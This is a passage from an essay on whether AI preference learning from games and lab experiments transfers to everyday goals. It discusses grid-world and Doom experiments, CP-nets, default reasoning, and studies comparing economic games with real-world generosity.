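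Wichers tested this in a small grid world. A program earns reward by pressing a button to collect apples. If it takes too many, a simulated human gets angry and starts taking them back. The program can prevent this by switching on an electric fence, but the fence costs reward at every step, so the program does best if it can tell when the human is about to get angry.

Wichers then trained a second network to predict whether the human was content, using the first program's internal activity and only 50 labelled examples. It scored 0.93, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A similar network using the picture of the game scored 0.80. In a control experiment, losing apples to the human no longer lowered the program's reward, and the score of the network using its internal activity fell to 0.79. This suggests that the program had learned about the human's anger because its own reward depended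 on it.

Wichers and three others took the idea further in 2020 at AI Safety Camp, where small teams work on safety research. In the grid world, their best predictor built on the program's network scored 0.91, but a predictor working from the picture now scored 0.89. They also tried the shooting game Doom, where a monster stood in for the human and its "preference" was whether it was attacking the program or an infected marine. Both kinds of predictor scored 0.82. The team dropped the project because using the program's network offered no advantage over using the screen.

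The designers wrote both of these preferences. The one in the grid world was a limit on apples, and the one in Doom was the target of an attack, which is hardly a preference at all. A team member later explained that they had chosen the preferences mostly by intuition, looking for ones that were neither too easy nor too hard to predict. The experiments can show whether a network contains information about a variable in the game's code, but not what people prefer. A better result would have made the method more promising for use with people, but the disappointing result does not show that it would fail with them.

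### Players with aims of their own

Both arguments have limits. Nguyen accepts that when he plays poker for money, his goals inside and outside the game match. A program that inferred from a professional poker player's games that she wanted to win would be right, though it would need data from more of her life to infer what she wanted the money for.

Players can also have several aims in a game with a single official goal. For *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024), Gao, Liu and colleagues surveyed 30 experienced players of Honor of Kings, an online game between two teams of five. Each player could vote for up to five goals from a list of eight, or add their own. Victory was among the top five, but a high MVP score, which rates an individual's performance, got more votes. The other three were high participation, more highlight moments and more resources.

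The researchers then trained an AI teammate to help with the four personal goals. They started with a program trained to win and estimated how well a player would do on those goals alongside it. The new program learned from how far its actions improved on that baseline:

$$\Delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[G^H \mid s,a\big] - V_H(s)$$

Here *G*ᴴ is the player's total future reward on the four goals, with later rewards counting for less. The first term is the total expected if the program takes action *a* in situation *s*, and *V*_H(*s*) is the total expected with the original teammate. Subtracting this baseline keeps the program from being rewarded for what the player would have achieved anyway. A version without the baseline followed the player for the whole match and won much less often.

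With the new teammate, players did better on all four personal goals and rated it higher overall. Their teams won slightly less often, with the win rate falling from 52% to 46.7% for stronger players and from 34% to 30% for weaker ones. With only 30 people playing 20 matches each, these differences could be due to chance, although the win rate also fell slightly in a simulated test with 10,000 games per program. If a program were designed on the assumption that players mainly wanted to win, it would have no basis for offering them the teammate they preferred.

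This is evidence that a stipulated goal can leave out some of what players want, even during the game. It does not bring the data much closer to everyday life, because an MVP score also exists only in the game.

### Games that people invent

Open-ended games let players choose their own goals. To study this, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, let people explore a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to invent a single-player game. They collected 98 usable games and translated each by hand into a short program that scores a record of someone's play.

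The inventors had similar ideas for games, such as throwing balls and stacking blocks, and nobody proposed stacking balls. The researchers counted 126 different structures in the programs. The five most common made up almost half of all uses, while 63 appeared only once. One person's game was to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

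Davidson and colleagues also built a model that generates new games from the same kinds of parts. When its games had the same broad features as human ones, 100 judges rated them about as fun and human-like as the originals. This is good evidence that people put goals together by reusing familiar parts and adding restrictions of their own.

The invented games are weak evidence of what their inventors wanted. The inventors had to include a scoring system, the researchers paid them for taking part, and they had little reason to care the next day whether a ball landed in a bin. People can abandon a goal they chose freely as easily as one a designer set. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that not every goal is equivalent to a game, and that it isn't obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program. But some everyday goals are very like games. Davidson and colleagues mention Gareth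 Wild, who set out to park in every space in a supermarket car park.

### How firmly players separate games from life

Nguyen's account depends on a fairly firm boundary between a game and the rest of life. He describes a player as having two layers, a temporary self that cares only about winning and an enduring self in the background that can end the game. He argues that the player isn't just pretending to want to win, because pretence produces different behaviour. A con man who pretends to love a millionaire does whatever will convince the victim, even if it harms them, whereas a player's choices actually aim at winning.

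The philosopher Elisabeth Camp (2023), in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in “Games”*, thinks this reply leaves the two sides at an impasse, because the sceptic can accept everything Nguyen says about how players act and feel and still call it pretence. The dispute hardly matters for preference learning, because a program that predicts the wish to win will continue after the game will be wrong whether the wish was temporary or pretended.

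Camp's own, more important objection is that players rarely shut out ordinary life as completely as Nguyen suggests. In her experience, even skilled and absorbed players stay aware of their relationships with the other people at the table, and this affects which moves appeal to them. Some start out playing for the struggle and come to really want to win. The boundary between the game and ordinary life is even looser in role-playing games such as World of Warcraft, and in children's games, where haggling over the rules can take as much energy as playing.

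Camp also thinks that people's moves reflect on them. One reason she hates Monopoly is that playing it shows she is capable of enjoying ruthlessness, even if she can put it aside afterwards. Brenda Romero's board game Train relies on players feeling this way about their moves. They work to move yellow pieces efficiently across the board, then realise that in the story they have been shipping prisoners to concentration camps. Romero designed it to make them feel complicit, although they were only pursuing the game's goal.

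If Camp is right, moves in a game reflect the player's character and relationships as well as the stipulated goal, in unknown proportions. This gives some support to the claim that dispositions transfer, but her case rests mainly on examples and her own experience, so it cannot show how strong the effect is. She also describes how a game could change the player. Habits of attention learned in a game can persist after it ends, so someone who plays Monopoly only to humour a child may become quicker to notice chances to exploit other people's money troubles. A model of that player's goal in the game might then predict some of their later behaviour, but only because playing had changed them.

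## Why everyday goals have exceptions and depend on context

A chess player knows exactly what counts as winning and which moves the rules forbid. Everyday goals are rarely defined so completely. They are usually defeasible, meaning they hold by default but give way when certain other facts are true, often facts nobody thought of beforehand. A player's disposable end differs from these goals because it lapses when the game is over.

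In an example from Shah and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to buy a diamond necklace. Suppose the necklace costs $2,000 and she has $3,000 in the bank. She believes her $1,800 rent has already gone out, but it is due on Friday. If the assistant buys the necklace, she will be $800 short on rent. Shah and colleagues think it should ask her to confirm first, or perhaps even refuse.

### Why Alice might not buy the necklace

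Alice might decide against the necklace because, although she still wants it, she wants to keep her flat more. Her reason for wanting it might also lapse, for example if she wanted it for her sister's wedding and the couple call off the wedding. Or her goal might have rested on a false belief, such as that the necklace's glass stones were diamonds.

The original example combines a false belief with an outweighed goal. Alice asks for the necklace because she is wrong about her bank balance. Once she knows her actual balance, she still wants the necklace, but paying the rent matters more to her.

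These explanations lead to different predictions when something else changes. If the rent was the reason Alice didn't buy the necklace, she will want to buy it once the shop cuts the price to $500, because she can then afford both. If the wedding is off, the discount makes no difference, but a new wedding date would. If the problem is that the stones are glass, she needs a different necklace.

Depending on the case, a good assistant would suggest that she wait until payday, drop the matter, or tell her about the glass. But her purchase history is the same in all three cases, because she didn't buy the necklace.

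### Goals with all else equal

Early planning programs in AI treated a goal as a test that each state of the world passes or fails. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, objected that this is too crude to guide choices. A hungry monkey may have the goal of getting bananas, but outcomes with bananas also differ in how long the monkey took, how good the bananas are and whether it slipped on a peel, so many of them are worse than many outcomes without bananas.

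They proposed that something is a goal if a person likes it at least as much as its opposite, with everything else held equal. In symbols, γ is a goal if

$$(\gamma, \omega) \succsim (\neg\gamma, \omega) \quad \text{for every } \omega$$

where ω stands for all the other facts about the outcome, ¬γ means that γ is false, and ≿ means "is at least as good as". The comparison applies only where both outcomes are possible.

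The necklace is a goal for Alice if she prefers having it to not having it, both when the rent is paid and when it is unpaid. But on Friday she has to choose between a necklace with the rent unpaid and no necklace with the rent paid. These outcomes differ in two ways, so the definition does not settle which is better. Wellman and Doyle accept this, and note that achieving a goal can leave someone worse off because of its effects on other things they care about.

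The definition therefore handles outweighed goals well. It also allows some cases where the reason for a goal no longer applies, since Alice can be indifferent to the necklace when there is no wedding and still count as having the goal. But it does not allow the preference to reverse. If she would dislike owning the necklace after a cancelled wedding, then neither having it nor lacking it is a goal.

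Wellman and Doyle's example of a reversal is a raincoat, which someone wants to wear in the rain but not in dry weather. To repair the goal, they suggest building in the condition (being either out of the rain or wearing a raincoat), looking for a more basic goal such as staying dry, or stating the goal only for rainy situations.

They also show that a person's goals can depend on how someone else describes the outcomes. Suppose a programmer lists "wearing a raincoat in dry weather" as a separate feature. Taking off the coat in dry weather then always changes another feature too. The only all-else-equal comparisons left are in the rain, where the person always prefers the coat, so wearing a raincoat becomes a goal even though what the person wants hasn't changed.

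Tasks with fixed goals can have these problems too. Wellman and Doyle point out that even in chess, a player may care about more than winning, such as draws or how one game fits into a tournament. The designer of a chess program can usually ignore these concerns, but ignoring Alice's rent would be a bad mistake.

### Conditional preference networks

If we know which facts can reverse a preference, we can write them down. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) describes a way to do this with a conditional preference network. For each variable, a person lists the other variables that affect their preference, then gives their preference for every combination of those variables' values. In one of the paper's examples, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with the fish soup but red with the vegetable soup.

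Alice's network needs only two short tables of preferences. She prefers the rent paid to unpaid, whether or not she has the necklace. She would rather have the necklace if the rent is paid, but not if it is unpaid, because then she would have to explain it to her landlord. These preferences are enough to rank all four outcomes.

| Rank | Rent | Necklace | Preferences the outcome goes against |
|---|---|---|---|
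| 1 | Paid | Bought | None |
| 2 | Paid | Not bought | Her preference about the necklace |
| 3 | Unpaid | Not bought | Her preference about the rent |
| 4 | Unpaid | Bought | Both |

Each outcome differs from the next in only one respect, so one statement from Alice is enough to rank each neighbouring pair. On Friday she chooses between the second outcome and the fourth, and she should keep her rent money.

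Alice never said that rent matters more than jewellery, but the network gives rent priority because going against a preference that other preferences depend on is worse than going against one of the dependent preferences. Boutilier and colleagues find it somewhat surprising that these networks produce such priorities by themselves. The result relies on the landlord, because if Alice wanted the necklace whether or not she had paid the rent, her two preferences would be independent. The network would still rank doing both first and doing neither last, but it could not rank paying only the rent against buying only the necklace.

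The networks are compact. Twenty yes-or-no variables produce more than a million possible outcomes, but if each variable depends on at most two others, the person needs to fill in no more than 80 rows. A program can also quickly find the best outcome when some facts are fixed. It starts with the variables that depend on nothing, gives each its preferred value, and works down to the ones that depend on them.

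Boutilier and colleagues describe an application to multimedia medical records, in which an author may want one item to appear only if another is hidden. A record has only a few parts, so its author can list everything that matters. To do the same before asking for the necklace, Alice would need to have thought of the rent, a dentist's bill, a burglary next door and a friend who has just bought the same necklace.

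### Exceptions nobody listed

Default reasoning allows a program to act without checking every possible exception. In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add more, but new information can defeat a conclusion drawn from a default rule. In *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), the philosopher John Horty uses default rules to explain what reasons are. On his account, a fact is a reason for an action when it triggers a default rule that favours the action.

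An assistant might have these two defaults:

- **D1:** if Alice asks for something, buy it.
- **D2:** if a purchase would leave her unable to pay the rent, do not make it.

When Alice asks for the necklace and the assistant knows nothing else, only D1 applies, so it should buy the necklace. Once it sees her bank balance, D2 also applies. Their conclusions conflict, and the assistant should follow D2 because it has higher priority. The assistant can no longer draw its earlier conclusion, even though it has only gained information.

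Horty also deals with undercutting, in which a new fact cancels a reason for doing something without giving a reason against it. Suppose a friend sent the request from Alice's phone as a joke. The message is then no reason to buy the necklace, but it isn't a reason against buying it either, so buying it could still make sense if Alice happens to want one.

This separates the explanations of Alice's decision. If the goal was outweighed, the default still applies but a stronger one overrides it. If the reason lapsed, the fact that triggered the default is no longer true, and if the belief was false, that fact was never true.

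Priorities can have exceptions too, and Horty's account derives these priorities through further default reasoning. Paying rent normally comes before buying jewellery, but that priority might not hold if the landlord has offered Alice an extra month and the necklace is a family heirloom that goes to auction tomorrow.

Horty applies the account to the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's argument that, because a fact can count in favour of an action in one situation and not in another, morality has no general principles. But D1 and D2 are general rules, and Alice's request still counts as a reason in some situations and not in others. So a program may still have general rules to learn even though reasons vary with context.

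*Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation* (Boutilier, 1994) presents a logic that derives goals from statements about what is usually the case as well as statements about what someone prefers. For Alice, the assumption that people who order jewellery can normally pay their rent would support the purchase until her balance became known.

Default reasoning lets a program act when its list of exceptions is incomplete, but somebody has to supply the rules that override a goal. An assistant that has only D1 will buy the necklace even if it has access to the bank balance.

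### Plans that stay open to revision

People don't revise their goals every time they learn something new. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman argues that they are right not to, because deliberation takes time and other plans soon come to depend on a decision. Once Alice has decided to buy the necklace on Saturday, she may choose a dress to go with it and arrange to meet her sister near the shop. She can still change her mind, but the default is to keep to her plan.

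In one of Bratman's examples, a person chooses the theatre over a piano concert, then arrives to find that the tickets cost more than expected. Reconsidering might change the decision, but the improvement might not be worth the effort. Suppose Alice finds that her necklace costs $40 more than she thought. If she reconsidered, she would pick a different one and be better off by the equivalent of $15. But reconsidering would take an hour that she values at $25, so it is reasonable for her to buy the first necklace.

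She wouldn't actually do this sum. Bratman thinks people mostly rely on habits that determine when they stop and think, and he judges those habits by how well they serve people in the long run. But if Alice comes to believe that she cannot buy the necklace, she can no longer rationally intend to buy it, whatever her habits.

A program that learns from behaviour and treats the purchase as a fresh choice would infer that Alice prefers the first necklace at its new price. But she was carrying out a plan, so the purchase is better evidence of what she preferred when she made the plan.

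Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, had earlier sketched a design for an artificial planner with the same balance. A filter discards options that clash with the planner's existing plans, so the planner doesn't have to weigh every option. A second mechanism, the filter override, specifies when the planner should consider a clashing option anyway.

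Saving the money for rent conflicts with Alice's plan to buy the necklace, so a filter alone would discard that option. A low-balance warning from her bank ought to trigger the override. She would then deliberate, and might still decide to buy the necklace. Bratman and colleagues point out that it is hard to set how sensitive the override should be. If it is too sensitive, the planner keeps reopening decisions and gains little from having plans, but if it isn't sensitive enough, the planner misses important changes.

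People's preferences include the conditions under which they would reconsider a plan, so an assistant that learns only the plan can make mistakes. If Alice has bought jewellery every spring for five years without any trouble paying her rent, her record clearly shows her goal but contains no example of what would make her abandon it.

### What data from one context cannot reveal

This is a general limit on learning from choices, and the proof is short. Let *R*(*s*, *c*) be Alice's true reward for option *s* in context *c*. Suppose that every observation comes from a single context, *c*₀, in which she has plenty of money. Now define a second reward function:

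$$R'(s,c) = R(s,c) + g(s,c), \qquad \text{where } g(s,c_0) = 0 \text{ for every } s$$

The function *g* describes her exceptions. It is zero in the observed context and can have any value elsewhere. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the probability that she prefers option A to option B in *c*₀ is

$$P'(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R'(A,c_0)-R'(B,c_0))}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A,c_0)-R(B,c_0))}} = P(A \succ B)$$

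The two functions give the same probability for every comparison, so they fit the data equally well. This holds for the Bradley–Terry rule and any other choice rule in which only the rewards in the current context affect the choice.

Suppose buying the necklace has a reward of 2 when Alice has plenty of money, and not buying it has a reward of 0. She then buys it 88% of the time. Under one hypothesis, she makes no exceptions, so she also buys it 88% of the time when her rent is at risk. Under another, *g* subtracts 6 from the reward for buying when her rent is at risk. The reward is then −4, and she buys the necklace less than 2% of the time.

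More data from *c*₀ will not help. If *D* is the data, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(R' \mid D)}{P(R \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid R')}{P(D \mid R)} \times \frac{P(R')}{P(R)} = \frac{P(R')}{P(R)}$$

because *D* is equally likely under both hypotheses. A program that began by thinking them equally plausible will still think so after a million purchases.

A second environment can resolve the ambiguity that Ng and Russell described. For everyday goals, it helps only if it includes the exception, because the reward itself changes with the context.

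Observing every context is rarely practical, since twenty yes-or-no facts about Alice's life produce over a million combinations. Assumptions about how the facts work together can greatly reduce the number of contexts that must be observed. If each fact changes the gap between two options by a fixed amount, whatever the other facts are, then reliable measurements in 21 well-chosen contexts are enough, with one as a starting point and one for each fact. But this assumption may be wrong, since an overdue bill, for example, might matter only if Alice has also lost her job.

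Fixed-goal tasks deliberately hold the relevant context constant. For example, none of the Enduro clips that raters compared in 2017 included a carsick passenger. Real shopping records have the same limitation if they all come from months when Alice was well off. A reward model built from a language model might still predict that rent comes before jewellery, because it has learned about both from text. That prediction could be very useful, but it would not be based on her choices.

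Context also affects what we can infer from a choice. Stuart Armstrong gives an example in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (2020). Someone orders Sichuan hot pot, says how good it was and comes back for more. This is normally good evidence that they like it, but it is much weaker evidence if they owe money to the mobster who owns the restaurant and sometimes cooks the dish. A program needs assumptions about how to interpret behaviour in each setting, and it can't get them from the behaviour alone.

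An assistant could still avoid some mistakes by being less certain about its goal. Shah and colleagues recommend treating a stated reward function as evidence about what its designers want rather than as definitive. Inverse reward design is a working method that implements this idea.

### A missing variable, or no settled preference

There are two views about what *g* represents. According to the missing-variable view, Alice has one settled set of preferences over complete situations, and her goals seem to have exceptions only because our descriptions leave things out. According to the construction view, she works out many of her preferences when a choice arises, so there may be no complete function to find.

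Standard decision theory supports the missing-variable view. Wellman and Doyle say that a description of outcomes must distinguish every consequence that a person cares about and can affect. A description that mentions the necklace but not the rent fails this requirement. Once we add the rent, Alice's preferences over the four outcomes are stable.

Hunger is a similar case in Armstrong's post. People want food when they are hungry and don't want it when they are full. We can write this as a single reward function that depends on both food and hunger, although it looks like two functions that alternate. In reply, Rohin Shah agreed that a complicated enough reward function can account for any behaviour.

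That flexibility is also the main weakness of the missing-variable view. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One explanation is that the person likes apples more. If we put no limits on the utility function, another is that it gives a value of 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases. Both explanations fit, but the second doesn't help predict what the person will buy next.

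A complete description would also have to include the past. If Alice promised her sister that she would wear the necklace, the value of buying it depends on something she said weeks ago. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that ordinary reward functions cannot easily represent keeping a promise unless a designer builds the relevant history into each state. They also point out that people could not feasibly compute many theoretically possible utility functions, which makes them less plausible as accounts of what people want.

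Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a decision has three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as beauty, prudence and loyalty. The person then tries to weigh these standards against each other in a way that suits the context, and finally chooses using the resulting ranking, which may have gaps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not think people go through all three stages every time, since people can act out of habit. One of their examples of a gap is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone could reasonably find neither option better without finding them equally good.

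Armstrong doubts that a single reward function would be safe to learn, even though one can always be found. In his example, people normally refuse heroin when asked, but normally say yes if asked after someone has given it to them, and the wording of the question can reverse either answer. A program that assumes people know their own reward function has to fit all of these answers to it. He expects the result to need "epicycles on epicycles" and to confuse preferences with biases. Shah agrees that learning this way would be very strange and probably unsafe.

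The two views make different predictions if the missing-variable view counts only facts that Alice would say she cares about as variables. If her preferences are already settled, she should give the same answer to two questions about the same complete situation, apart from random error, regardless of the questions' wording or order. As a program learns more of the relevant facts, its predictions should keep improving until only the random error is left.

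On the construction view, some inconsistency should remain no matter how many facts the program has. Alice's answer might depend on whether the question made her think of her sister or her savings. A small improvement to one option might also fail to settle a choice. Suppose she can't decide between the necklace and a weekend away with her sister. If she values them exactly equally, adding a $20 hotel voucher should make her choose the weekend, but if she has no way to compare them, she may still be unable to choose.

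The evidence so far gives some support to the construction view. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have incomplete preferences. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a 2026 lecture on training language models, Nathan Lambert says that raters' preferences break the assumptions behind a single utility function in several ways. The preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, and can be circular when the options are complex. Dependence on context is consistent with both views, because a missing variable would also produce it. Dependence on framing is harder to explain under the missing-variable view, and experiments can test whether it is common and large. Lambert also treats it as an open question whether labels collected at work reflect what end users want.

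Each view is probably right about some choices. Alice already wanted to keep her flat before she saw her bank balance, and would have said so if asked a month earlier, so the rent was a missing variable. But she may have to construct a preference between the necklace and the weekend away, especially if she has never compared anything like them before.

An assistant that knew enough about Alice's finances could therefore stop the first purchase without asking her. With the necklace and the weekend away, there might be no answer to predict until she has thought about it, and how the assistant asks could affect her decision.

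## Whether people choose in games as they do elsewhere

Alice may have no settled preference between the necklace and the weekend away, but she could still be generous or impatient. These dispositions would influence many of her choices without determining any of them. If people bring their dispositions into games, a game can measure something lasting about a player even if the player doesn't care about the game's goal.

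Economists have tested whether people choose in games as they do elsewhere, using games that take a few minutes and pay real money. The experimenter sets the rules and the payments but doesn't tell the players what to aim for, so one player may try to earn as much as possible while another tries to be fair. Players' dispositions should therefore be easier to see in these games than in one with a fixed goal, such as Pong. If dispositions don't transfer from these games to the real world, there is less reason to expect them to transfer from Pong.

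### Games that measure generosity and trust

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the split, and then neither player gets anything. In the trust game, the first player sends some money to the second, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to send back.

The public goods game involves a group. In one version, four players start with £10 each and choose how much to put into a common fund, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If player *i* contributes *g*ᵢ pounds, their earnings are

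$$10 - g_i + \frac{2\,(g_1+g_2+g_3+g_4)}{4}$$

Each pound a player contributes comes back to them as 50p. If everyone contributes everything, they all end up with £20, but a player who contributes nothing while the others give everything ends up with £25. A purely selfish player would therefore contribute nothing. Economists usually interpret contributions as a sign of cooperativeness, and giving in the dictator game as altruism.

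Many researchers expect to learn something about ordinary life from these games. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, reviewed 52 papers that used such games without any field data, all from the top five economics journals. In 34 of them, the researchers named a real setting to which they thought the games were relevant, such as charity, tipping, sibling rivalry or people's choice of tattoos. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla think these links are too loose, because defenders of a game can say it was never about the behaviour it failed to predict, and can easily find an analogy afterwards for the behaviour it did predict.

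### Levitt and List's objections

The economists Steven Levitt and John List set out the main case against generalising from these games in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (2007). They accept that people care about others, but they think laboratories exaggerate how much. In their model, a person's utility has a moral part and a financial part:

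$$U_i(a,v,n,s) = M_i(a,v,n,s) + W_i(a,v)$$

Here *a* is the action, *v* is the amount of money at stake, *n* is the strength of the social norm against the action, and *s* is how closely other people are watching. *W* is the value of the money and *M* is the moral cost or benefit.

Suppose Alice gains 5 units of utility from keeping all of a £10 prize instead of sharing it equally. Keeping it also causes her discomfort, which lowers her utility by 6 units when a researcher is watching and 3 when nobody is. She will share the money in the laboratory and keep it at home, although her utility function is the same in both places. Scrutiny is part of the context, and laboratory experiments usually hold it constant at a high level.

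List tested this with sports card dealers. In a laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, though nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers to make similar offers at a card show, where the dealers didn't know anyone was recording them. There, dealers gave better cards for higher offers only when their reputation depended on it. When buyers couldn't have the card graded or were unlikely to return, the price they offered had little relationship to the quality they got.

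Levitt and List discuss several other influences. In one dictator game, 46% of players gave at least $3 out of $10 under normal conditions, but only 16% did when the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what. Levitt and List note that two other studies cast doubt on this result. Stakes can matter too. When one team raised the sum from $10 to $100, the median offer fell from 40% to 20%.

Players can also bring their own context to a game, even when experimenters describe it abstractly. When researchers took the public goods game to the Orma, a community in East Africa, players recognised it as similar to the *harambee*, a collection that households make when the community builds a school or a road, and they gave generously.

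### Camerer's reply

The economist Colin Camerer wrote the best-known reply. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, summarise his argument that the features Levitt and List criticise matter less than they suggest, and that experimenters can change most of them when they need to. He found no evidence that experiments designed to match a particular setting fail to predict behaviour there. He also found that estimates of loss aversion (how much more people mind losing money than they like gaining it) and of the preference for immediate rewards differed about as much between two laboratories as between a laboratory and the field.

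Camerer argued that many experiments don't need to generalise to any particular setting, because their purpose is to find general principles. Kessler and Vesterlund disagree, because a general principle has to hold somewhere outside the experiment. They think that for most experiments, only the direction of an effect should be expected to carry over. This requires that the cause always push the result the same way, and that the differences between the laboratory and the field not reverse the effect.

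Getting the direction of an effect right is easier than getting its size right, but experiments can still get it wrong. In laboratory experiments, charity auctions in which everyone pays their bid raised more money than other ways of fundraising. In the field they raised less, because many potential donors stayed out of the auction, which the laboratory experiments had not allowed. Kessler and Vesterlund reasonably blame the missing option rather than the laboratory itself. The Atari and Minecraft datasets have a similar gap, since they include almost no decisions to stop playing.

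An assistant learning someone's preferences also needs to predict amounts as well as directions. It might know that Alice gives more when a cause is urgent, but not whether she would give £5 or £500. Kessler and Vesterlund themselves doubt that estimates of generosity will carry over to other settings. They liken predicting all other acts of charity from one to predicting a shopper's demand for every product from their demand for one.

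List has since defended laboratory experiments against people who thought his criticism had discredited them. In *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (2026), he argues that laboratory and field experiments measure different quantities, and that economists need both. In his example, giving in a dictator game is very responsive to its price, with an elasticity of 2.5, meaning that making it 1% cheaper to give increases giving by roughly 2.5%. He thinks that figure is informative about something, but it may not predict what would happen if a city introduced tax breaks for donations.

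### Predicting averages and predicting individuals

The card-dealer and anonymity experiments compare averages, but an assistant serving one person needs to predict that individual's choices. A game can predict one well and not the other. Suppose half the players in a game give £4 and half give nothing, and the same proportions hold when a charity collector approaches them later. The game predicts the average donation perfectly. But if the people who gave in the game are no more likely than the others to give to the collector, their choices in the game don't help predict which of them will give.

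A game can also overestimate the average but rank every person correctly, as it would if everyone gave the collector exactly a quarter of what they gave in the game. Benz and Meier (2008), in *Do People Behave in Experiments as in the Field?*, found a milder version of this when they compared people's gifts in an experiment with their donations in ordinary life. The two were somewhat correlated, but according to Levitt and List, people who had never given to the charities before gave them 60% of their money in the experiment.

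A correlation measures how well the game ranks people and ignores the average level. It is 1 if everyone's choices in the two settings lie on the same rising straight line, and 0 if there is no such relationship. A correlation of *r* is easier to interpret as a probability. If both behaviours follow bell curves, the chance that someone who is above the median in the game is also above the median outside it is

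$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

This is 50% with a correlation of 0, about 54% with 0.14, and about 73% with 0.65. These figures are only a rough guide, because many people give nothing, so donations don't follow a bell curve.

### Seven games and five requests for help

Most early studies compared one game with one behaviour, which made it easy to publish results that were due to chance. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) tried to be more systematic in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*. They recruited 363 people, mostly current and former students, who came to a laboratory at the London School of Economics on three days in the same week.

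On the first day, participants said how often they had done things like giving money to a charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second, they played two dictator games, two ultimatum games, two trust games and a public goods game. On the third, they did an unrelated task, collected £30 in notes and coins, and left one at a time, about three minutes apart. Outside the laboratory, a research assistant approached each of them with one of five requests for help.

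| Request outside the laboratory | People | Share who helped or gave |
|---|---|---|
| Carry two large, light boxes to the basement | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Give to the laboratory's research fund | 48 | 50% |

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez compared each of the eight kinds of decision in the games with the five requests and with a combined measure of the three requests for money, which made 48 correlations. The only one significant at the 5% level was between the amount people sent in the trust game and their gifts to the children's charity. Chance alone would produce two or three such results on average. According to LSE's summary of the published study, which counts 40 correlations, none was significant after correcting for the number of tests. The games predicted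 people's accounts of their past behaviour slightly better, but no correlation was above 0.2.

Players were fairly consistent within the games. About two-thirds of the correlations between different game decisions were significant, and most of those were positive. A program trained only on the second day's data could therefore have found apparently stable generosity and predicted players' choices in one game from their choices in another, without being able to predict who would lend a phone on their next visit.

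The study is better evidence against a strong relationship than against a weak one. Only six people refused to carry the boxes, so there was hardly any variation to predict. If the true correlation were 0.14, a test with 50 people would detect it only about one time in six.

That figure of 0.14 comes from a review of earlier research added to the published version of the paper, *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, report that 39.7% of the correlations in the review were significant and that the average correlation was 0.14. These results are more favourable to the games than those of the London experiment. They suggest that dispositions transfer a little, but too weakly to help much in predicting one person's next decision. If researchers were more likely to report positive results,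 the true average is lower.

### Making the game more like the request

Wang and Navarro-Martinez suspected that missing context was the problem. They designed four versions of the dictator game, each closer than the last to a particular situation outside the laboratory. Participants played one or two versions and came back a few days later for an unrelated session, where they received €15. As they crossed a university square afterwards, a woman with a charity bucket asked if they would like to contribute. A few weeks later they received an email about volunteering, and the researchers recorded which links they clicked.

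The last two columns show how closely giving in each game correlated with the two behaviours outside it.

| Version of the game | Average gift | Donation in the square | Interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Divide €5 with another participant | €1.38 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 2. Divide €5 with a medical charity | €2.24 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 3. As in 2, but after earning the €5 by typing | €1.34 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
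| 4. As in 3, but putting coins in a collector's bucket (€4.90 earned) | €1.21 | 0.65 | 0.03 |

Changing the recipient to a charity didn't help. People who gave nothing in the square had given that charity an average of €1.96 in the second game, perhaps because it is easy to be generous with money an experimenter has just given you. The biggest improvement came when participants had to earn the money first. Meeting the collector in person added a little more, but with only about 100 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

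This is the best result for games in this literature. But by the fourth version, the game closely resembled the behaviour it predicted. A woman with a bucket asked for money for a medical charity in almost exactly the same words another woman used in the square. The main differences were that the participants knew they were in an experiment and that the charities were similar but not the same.

It also no longer predicted interest in volunteering, which it had predicted weakly at best. The two behaviours outside the laboratory, giving in the square and interest in volunteering, barely correlated with each other either, with a correlation of 0.02 across 366 people. A program given data on someone's real donation would therefore have predicted their interest in volunteering no better than one given data on how they played a game. The difficulty is in predicting behaviour in one context from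 behaviour in another, whether or not either context is a game.

### How measurement error lowers correlations

Those who believe people have stable dispositions can explain some of these results well, because a single choice is a noisy measure of any lasting trait. A generous person may give little because she is in a hurry or has misread the instructions. Such noise makes the correlation between two behaviours weaker than the correlation between the dispositions behind them.

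Let ρ be the reliability of a measure, meaning the share of its variation between people that reflects lasting differences between them. If the errors in the two measures are independent, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\rho_{\text{game}} \times \rho_{\text{field}}}$$

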